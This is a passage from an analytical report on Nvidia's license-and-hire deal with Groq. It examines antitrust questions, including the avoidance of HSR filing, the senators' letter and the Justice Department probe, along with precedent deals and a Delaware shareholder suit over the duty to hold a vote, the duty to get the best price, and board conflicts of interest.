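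HSF Kramer argues on these grounds that license-and-hire deals do not normally break the rule. Companies have no duty to choose a structure that requires a filing, just as taxpayers have no duty to choose the one with the highest tax. The firm advises companies on mergers, so its clients benefit from this reading, but the cases support it. The firm also accepts an important exception for licenses that are non-exclusive on paper but exclusive in practice, for example because the owner dissolves after granting the license. Groq still exists, so the government would have to argue that it can no longer make real use of its chip designs or offer rivals a license worth having.

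The FTC staff could also change their view of non-exclusive licenses. They have reversed themselves before, when the FTC withdrew guidance from 2003 that special dividends, one-time payments to shareholders, could never be avoidance devices. A similar change for licenses would mainly affect future deals, because Nvidia could argue that it had relied on the staff's old position.

### The senators' letter

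Warren, Blumenthal and a third senator, Ron Wyden, had written to the Justice Department and the FTC on February 4, 2026. They asked the agencies to look into the Groq deal and five similar ones. On March 19, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Huang himself and asked for answers by April 3. They wanted to know:

- the status and specific terms of the deal;
- why Nvidia had licensed the technology and hired key employees instead of buying Groq, and whether it did so to avoid antitrust scrutiny;
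- which assets Nvidia would acquire or license, which employees it would hire and what they would do;
- who would own the LPU's intellectual property, and whether other companies could still license LPU designs.

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026) reported that the senators were investigating the deal. Both belonged to the minority party and could not force Nvidia to reply. Nvidia has not published any reply. Its report to shareholders covers part of the third point but does not explain why Nvidia chose a license.

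The senators cited the report about OpenAI as evidence that the deal had already affected competition. They wrote that the talks between OpenAI and Groq were "shut down" after the announcement, and that OpenAI "subsequently agreed" to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. This suggests that OpenAI turned to Nvidia because it had lost Groq. The senators did not mention that OpenAI had signed a large contract with Cerebras on the day of the Groq deal, or that Reuters had only one source for the claim about the talks. The reported talks support the senators' argument that OpenAI regarded Groq as a possible supplier, but they are weak evidence that the deal harmed competition.

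The senators' legal argument also misstates the rule against avoidance devices by replacing "the act" with "[antitrust law]" in the quotation. The act is the HSR Act, so the rule can require a filing but cannot make a deal illegal under section 7. The senators were right that the agencies can review a deal after it closes, a point Senator Warren's office (2026) repeated in its press release.

China promotes open standards for AI chips, and the senators also warned that a less competitive US industry could fall behind in the long run. This is a reason to care about competition among chipmakers generally, but whether the Groq deal reduced it depends on what Groq would have become without the deal.

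### The Justice Department's investigation

When the senators wrote their letters, the Justice Department was already investigating. The New York Times reported the investigation on September 9, 2026, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' summary of the article, the department began investigating soon after the deal was announced in December and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Nvidia did not deny the report in its statement.

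The company instead called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The Next Web wrote that this defends the deal's result without addressing whether Nvidia designed the structure to avoid scrutiny. Nvidia can reasonably point to that result, since it had the LP30 in full production within eight months. But that is a defense under section 7, where benefits to customers can matter, and it would not excuse a missing filing.

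Omeed Assefi, acting head of the department's antitrust division, called such deals a "red flag" in March 2026, the day before the senators wrote to Huang. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had discussed them in a January interview.

The New York Times reported that the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. A fine for failing to file would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. The maximum was $53,088 a day in 2025. At that rate, a violation that began on December 24, 2025 would have cost about $18 million by December 5, 2026, or roughly 0.1% of the $17 billion.

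The deal would be difficult to undo because a court could cancel the license but could not order the engineers to return to Groq, and the shareholders already have most of their money. A more practical remedy might require Nvidia to license its improvements to the LPU to other chipmakers, which would directly address the loss of competition in chip design. The government would first have to win a case under section 7 or the Sherman Act, or persuade Nvidia to settle.

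No charges, settlement or closure of the investigation had become public by early December 2026. On December 2, ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had ordered Nvidia to hand over evidence in a separate investigation into the possible smuggling of advanced chips.

### Earlier deals and reviews outside the United States

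Large technology companies had made several license-and-hire deals before Nvidia's deal with Groq. The table lists four, which together cost about a third of the $20 billion reported for Groq.

| Deal | Date | Reported price | Competition reviews known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | UK, Germany, European Union and United States |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | United States |
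| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | None |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica | September 2025 | More than $900 million | None |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | United States |

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which developed language models and a chatbot called Pi, is the best precedent because several authorities decided whether it was a merger. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and took a non-exclusive license. In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that this was a merger under British law. It reasoned that the team, with its know-how and the license, made up at least part of a business. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

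Germany's competition authority also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger but had no jurisdiction, because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission likewise considered the deal a merger, but dropped the case after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves.

The Groq deal would very likely be a merger under the CMA's reasoning too, since Nvidia also took a license and hired most of the design team. The CMA's reason for clearing Microsoft applies less easily to Nvidia. Groq was small, like Inflection, but it had a nearly finished chip that turned out to be very fast, and Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips far more than Microsoft dominated chatbots.

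No authority outside the United States is publicly known to have reviewed the Groq deal. The CMA normally has four months after a completed merger becomes public to start an in-depth investigation, so its deadline probably passed in April 2026. The EU could have acted only if a member state with the power to review the deal had referred it. Groq's small sales in Europe made a referral less likely.

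Google's deal with Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, shows how little independence a licensor may keep. Google took a non-exclusive license and hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and the research team. The startup Cognition acquired the rest of the company that same month, according to Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal. Groq has lasted much longer after its deal and has raised new money, which supports Nvidia's argument that the license left a real company behind.

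Enfabrica made chips that connect large numbers of AI processors. Nvidia hired Enfabrica's chief executive and licensed its technology three months before the Groq deal. The senators treated this as part of a pattern. Two such deals in one year suggest that Nvidia prefers this structure, but they don't show whether it wants to avoid reviews, move quickly or leave unwanted parts of a startup behind.

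### What a full review did to the Arm purchase

A full review can end a deal, as happened when Nvidia tried to buy Arm. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to most of the chip industry, including many of Nvidia's rivals. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy it from the Japanese investment company SoftBank for $40 billion. UK and EU authorities opened in-depth investigations, and the FTC sued to block the purchase in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use its control of Arm to weaken competitors that depended on Arm's designs. Nvidia gave up in February 2022, after 17 months, and SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance.

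The government had a much stronger case against Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm than it would have had against the Groq deal, because so many companies relied on Arm. But the FTC did not have to show that Arm and Nvidia sold competing products, so calling Groq's technology complementary would not have guaranteed an easy review.

Nvidia kept a 20-year license to Arm's technology after its attempt to buy Arm failed, and regulators did not object. Arm still had its engineers and continued to supply Nvidia's rivals. Groq's design team left as part of its licensing deal with Nvidia, so the deal is only partly comparable to an ordinary license.

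A review of the Groq deal might well have ended in approval. During the review, Groq would have had to remain an independent competitor, with its own engineers and negotiations with customers such as OpenAI. The delay could also have hurt Groq, since engineers and customers often leave a company whose future is uncertain. But the agencies would have seen the contract and Nvidia's internal documents while they could still stop the deal or demand changes, before Groq's team moved to Nvidia.

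## Whether the deal was a sale that needed a shareholder vote

On October 2, 2026, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin sued over the Nvidia deal in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury. Both are engineers who left Groq before the deal but kept their shares. They argue that Groq in effect sold its business to Nvidia, and that its directors therefore owed shareholders a vote and a fair price.

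They mainly argue that Groq's value lay in its technology together with the team that could develop it, and that Nvidia got both. According to Kwon, they say shareholders were left with little more than a shell. HWSW's *Perlik a Groq-ot a trükkös Nvidia-agyelszívás miatt* (2026), from a Hungarian technology news site, reports allegations that the board did not ask for the shareholder approval it needed, made no real effort to get the highest price, had conflicts of interest, and handed Groq's most valuable assets to Nvidia.

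The defendants are Groq's directors and a former officer, according to Law360. Downing also describes a suit against the board, but Kwon includes Nvidia among the defendants. Nvidia was the other party in the negotiation and had no duty to look after Groq's shareholders. To hold Nvidia liable, the plaintiffs would have to show that it knowingly helped Groq's directors violate their duties.

Rubin and Serebrin say the deal cost ordinary shareholders billions of dollars. Damages are the obvious remedy, because a court can't send the engineers back to Groq.

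### Class and derivative claims

In a class action, a few shareholders sue on behalf of everyone who suffered the same harm, and any money recovered is shared among all of them. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on behalf of the company for harm done to it, and the company gets the money. Delaware courts tell the two apart by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery.

Denying shareholders a vote harms them directly, so that claim suits a class action. The claim that Groq accepted too little for its license is harder to classify. Groq received the $17 billion, so a low price would have harmed the company first, which points to a derivative claim. But if Groq then used the money to buy out its shareholders too cheaply, they were also harmed directly.

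A derivative suit has drawbacks for the plaintiffs, who must first ask the board to sue or show that too many directors have conflicts for the request to make sense. They must also have owned shares at the time of the deal and generally keep them until the case ends. 金融界 writes that Rubin and Serebrin still hold their shares, but Law360 calls them former stockholders. Any money recovered would go to Groq or its successor, so it would partly benefit investors who joined in 2026, long after the deal.

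### When Delaware law requires a vote

A board can normally license technology, sign contracts and sell property without asking shareholders. But under Section 271 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the holders of a majority of a company's voting stock must approve any decision to "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of its property and assets, including its goodwill.

The leading test for "substantially all" comes from *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974). Signal, by then a conglomerate, wanted to sell its oil and gas subsidiary for $480 million. The court said a vote is necessary if the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's "existence and purpose". Signal did not need a vote, even though oil was its original business.

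In *Hollinger v. Hollinger International* (2004), a newspaper company sold London's Daily Telegraph but kept the Chicago Sun-Times and other papers. The court held that "substantially all" means "essentially everything". Because the remaining business was profitable, the sale did not need a shareholder vote. The court also rejected the argument that the Telegraph's prestige made it special, because the test is whether a sale leaves shareholders with an economically different investment.

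*Katz v. Bregman* (1981) held that a sale of about half a company needed a shareholder vote, but the judge in *Hollinger* doubted that this ruling was consistent with the statute's wording.

| Case | What the company sold | Approximate size | Vote required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gimbel* | Oil and gas subsidiary | 26% of assets, 41% of net worth, 15% of revenue | No |
| *Katz* | Canadian subsidiary | 51% of assets, 45% of sales | Yes |
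| *Hollinger* | Telegraph newspapers | 57% of asset value, half of revenue | No |

### How much of Groq went to Nvidia

The answer for Groq depends heavily on the measure. The August 2026 funding round implies that what Groq kept was worth about $2.5 billion. If that is a fair value, the shares come out as follows:

| Measure | Approximate share that went to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Revenue from existing products and customers | 0% |
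| Technology alone, at the $2.5 billion in Nvidia's accounts | 50% |
| Groq's value in September 2025 | 64% |
| Everything Nvidia recorded, including goodwill | 87% |

The first figure is zero because Nvidia bought no products or customer contracts. It is a poor guide, though, since Groq's revenue was tiny and its investors were paying for future chips. The 87% is the $16.9 billion of assets Nvidia recorded, divided by the sum of that amount and the $2.5 billion Groq kept. It comes closest to "essentially everything", but most of the $16.9 billion is goodwill, which includes the workforce. If a court decides that Groq never owned its workforce and so could not sell it, the share falls toward 50%, which would be too little to require a vote under *Hollinger*.

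The second half of the *Gimbel* test favors the plaintiffs. A license that costs nearly three times the company's last valuation and takes away its chip designers is out of the ordinary. Shareholders who had a stake in the next LPU now have, at most, a stake in a data center business, which is economically a different investment.

Alex Davis's remark to CNBC that Nvidia was getting everything except the cloud business could also weaken the defense's case. Davis chairs Groq and is a leading investor in it, so the plaintiffs can cite the remark as evidence of how he understood the deal at the time.

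### Whether a license and mass hiring count as a sale

Even if the deal covered essentially all of Groq's assets, the plaintiffs have to show that Groq sold, leased or exchanged them. Section 271 does not mention licenses, although startup charters often do. A widely used model charter for venture-backed companies treats an exclusive license of substantially all assets as a sale and gives investors the same rights. Groq's lawyers could argue that the legislature would have added licenses to the statute if it had wanted shareholders to vote on them, and that even when investors bargain for extra protection, it usually covers only exclusive licenses.

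Groq's continued ownership of the technology doesn't settle whether it needed a shareholder vote, because section 271 also covers leases, and a company that leases out its factory still owns it. But a non-exclusive license restricts the owner's use less than a lease does. Groq may keep using its designs and license them to others, while the owner of a leased factory can't use it until the lease ends.

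The plaintiffs would reply that Groq's remaining rights have little practical value. M.G. Siegler, who writes about the technology industry, called the term "non-exclusive" a way to make the deal look less like an acquisition and doubted that anyone else would get access to the technology. This argument would be much weaker if Groq successfully licensed the technology to even one rival.

It is harder to decide whether Nvidia's hiring of Groq's engineers counts toward a sale. Employees are not a company's property, and the engineers could have resigned to join Nvidia without anyone's permission. If they had all done so in the same week, with no license, shareholders would have had no vote under section 271. On this view, Nvidia's job offers can't turn a license into a sale.

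However, the price suggests that Groq provided more than a license. It received $17 billion for a license to technology that Nvidia valued at $2.5 billion. Groq also described the departures as part of the agreement in its own announcement. Companies usually have contracts with their engineers about trade secrets, and Groq could have used them to make a mass move slower and riskier. A company can sell its agreement not to enforce such rights. The defense can answer that $2.5 billion is only what the technology would cost to recreate, and that it was worth far more to Nvidia. Drafts of the contract would help settle this, especially if they show that Nvidia could pay less or withdraw if too few engineers accepted its job offers.

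Estimates of how many people moved also differ. In *Nvidia Groq Update*, the blogger ossa-ma put the number at about 550, or 90% of the staff, while Kwon put it at 150 to 200 engineers. Ossa-ma's figures imply that Groq had about 610 employees. If it lost only 150 to 200 of them, it kept at least two thirds of its staff, though perhaps few chip designers.

Delaware's courts tend to respect the legal form that companies choose. In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), a company sold all its assets for the buyer's shares and then dissolved. A shareholder objected that this was in effect a merger, which would have given him the right to have a court set the value of his shares. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the result was the same but ruled that the company could choose either procedure. Groq's directors can argue that they were also free to choose a license.

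But the company in *Hariton* had held the shareholder vote required by law for a sale of assets, and Groq held none. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), the same court ruled that a legally permitted step can still be improper if directors use it to treat shareholders unfairly. The plaintiffs therefore have a better chance arguing from the purpose of section 271 than from its wording. Shareholders vote on such sales because the sale ends the business they invested in, and the Groq deal largely did that. Still, a judge would have to read "sell, lease or exchange" more broadly than the leading cases have, and the claim under section 271 looks weaker than the claims about price and conflicts.

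A vote might also have changed little. Approval takes only a majority of the shares, and investors with large holdings can give it in writing without a meeting. Groq's investors were about to more than double their money, so Rubin and Serebrin would probably have lost the vote. But the board would have had to tell shareholders the relevant facts, including what Nvidia was offering the executives.

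### The duty to get the best price

In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), a cosmetics company's board favored one bidder in a takeover battle. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once the sale or breakup of a company is inevitable, directors must try to get the best price reasonably available. Later cases extended the duty to most sales of control. The duty exists because shareholders bought out for cash get only one chance to be paid for the company's future.

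Nvidia did not take control of Groq, so the usual trigger for *Revlon* is missing. Whether its reasoning still fits depends more on what happened to the shares than on the word "license". According to 金融界, the plaintiffs say some shareholders had to cash out at a price that ignored the technology's future growth and its value in combination with Nvidia's products. Axios mentioned only cash for former staff. The reasoning fits well if Groq took back their shares for cash, because they then lost their part in its future as they would have in a takeover, but it fits poorly if they received a dividend and kept their shares.

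The plaintiffs have some evidence of a hurried process. The three weeks Ross described left little time to find out whether AMD, Google or OpenAI would pay more for the same technology and team. No rival offer for a license is publicly known.

Speed alone would not make the directors liable. In *Lyondell v. Ryan* (2009), the board of a chemical company agreed to a $13 billion sale within a week and did not look for other buyers. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors because the company's charter protected them from damages for carelessness, as Delaware law allows, and the shareholders could not show bad faith. If Groq's charter has such a clause, Rubin and Serebrin need to prove disloyalty or bad faith. The clause can protect officers only against direct claims such as a class action, so the former officer would be more exposed to a derivative suit.

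The plaintiffs' complaint about Groq's tax bill is hard to reconcile with their claim under section 271, because Groq would also have owed tax on a sale of its assets, with or without a vote.

### Conflicts of interest on the board

金融界 reports that the plaintiffs accuse the board of serious conflicts of interest and say managers made large gains while other shareholders were paid too little. They argue that insiders could accept a lower price for their shares because Nvidia was paying them separately.

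Suppose a group of executives owns 10% of Groq's vested shares and will get 30% of any stock that Nvidia sets aside for staff. If Nvidia moves $1 billion from the license fee to the staff package, the executives lose $100 million on their shares and gain $300 million in Nvidia stock, before tax. A former employee with 0.1% of the shares loses $1 million and gains nothing. Nvidia pays the same total either way, so it has no reason to object.

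But the $3 billion of Nvidia stock may not have been an extra payment, since it reportedly replaced unvested Groq shares. Buyers of startups commonly replace such shares because employees would otherwise lose them by changing jobs. If Nvidia paid no more for an unvested share than Groq's shareholders received for a vested one, the package took little from anyone. The plaintiffs' theory is much stronger if some executives received far more than their unvested shares were worth. A list of each person's Groq shares on December 24, 2025 would resolve most of this question.

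Ross's position was the most awkward because he talked to Huang about the deal on Groq's behalf and then went to work for him. Most of his estimated $950 million presumably came from his Groq shares, which gave him a strong reason to want a high price, but he also had a future employer to please. A court would want to know whether he discussed his job and pay before the two sides settled the price, and what he told the other directors.

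Investors on the board had a different interest. All shareholders were paid at the $20 billion valuation, according to ossa-ma, so a low price would have hurt the funds too, which is good evidence that they did not deliberately sell too cheaply. Yet a fund may prefer quick cash to a better offer next year, and it can buy into the remaining company. Two funds, Disruptive and Infinitum, led Groq's $650 million round six months later, according to The MBS Group's *Groq secures $650m funding as leadership shifts after Nvidia licensing*. As far as is known, former employees had no comparable chance to invest. That difference would matter if the funds were already planning their investment when the board approved the deal.

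If most directors had conflicts and nobody independent approved the deal, the court could apply its strictest test, entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Since March 2025, Delaware law has made this test easier to avoid. It is generally enough for informed, disinterested directors to approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. When most of the board has conflicts, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

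Even an unfair process does not guarantee damages. In the *Trados* case (2013), a startup's directors sold it for $60 million. Managers got $7.8 million through a bonus plan, investors with preferred shares got the rest, and holders of common shares got nothing. The judge found the process unfair but ruled for the directors, because the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale. Groq's common shares were clearly worth something, so a lawsuit over its deal would depend on how much more a careful board could have obtained.

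### The defense and the state of the case

Groq says it will fight the suit, which it calls meritless. The company also says the license created exceptional value for its investors and employees, according to HWSW. The directors and the former officer may make different arguments in court.

| Possible defense | Raised in Groq's public reply? |
|---|---|
| The deal created great value for investors and employees | Yes |
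| The price was nearly three times the last valuation | Not expressly |
| Groq still owns its technology and runs its own business | No, though its 2025 announcement stressed both the non-exclusive license and its independence |
| The engineers were free to leave, so Groq could not sell them | No |
| Disinterested directors approved the deal after taking advice | No |
| The charter protects directors from damages for carelessness | No |

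The premium over Groq's September 2025 valuation is the easiest defense to understand, and it makes a claim for many billions in damages hard to prove. But that valuation came before the LP30 was ready and before Nvidia had shown what it would pay, which weakens the defense. Compared with the roughly $14 billion discussed in later funding talks, the premium was only 43%.

Paul Hastings (2025), a large US law firm, announced that it had advised Groq on the license with a team that included a dozen partners. Directors may rely in good faith on expert advice, so this counts somewhat in their favor. But lawyers who negotiate a contract do not replace independent directors or a bank that looks for other buyers.

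No ruling or settlement had become public by early December 2026. Defendants usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case before the two sides exchange documents. At that stage, the judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and ask only whether they describe a "reasonably conceivable" claim. Seward & Kissel's *Employment Litigation Roundup* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court revived an unrelated suit that year because the lower court had weighed the evidence too early. The low standard gives the claims about conflicts a fair chance of surviving, but it helps the plaintiffs less with the section 271 claim because that dispute is largely about what the statute means.

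### What a ruling could change

HWSW expects this case to be one of the most important in the US against license-and-hire deals. The Justice Department investigation described by The Next Web is about whether Nvidia avoided antitrust review, so it could end without a decision on what Groq owed its shareholders.

If the court holds that section 271 covers such a deal, Delaware startups would need majority shareholder approval for similar deals. A startup with a few large investors could get that in days, so buyers would keep most of the speed that makes these deals attractive. Small shareholders would mainly gain information about the deal rather than power over it.

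Even if the plaintiffs lose on the vote, a ruling on conflicts of interest could have a larger effect than the ruling on the vote. Boards would have a strong reason to let disinterested directors negotiate, to approach other buyers, and to settle the license price before the buyer discusses jobs with the founders. Buyers might also have to shift money from pay packages to the license fee, which would help investors and former employees at the expense of the people who join the buyer.

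If the judge dismisses the whole case, startup employees could still try to protect themselves by contract. A charter or stock agreement could require a shareholder vote whenever the startup licenses its main technology to a company that also hires most of the startup's engineers, even if the license is non-exclusive.
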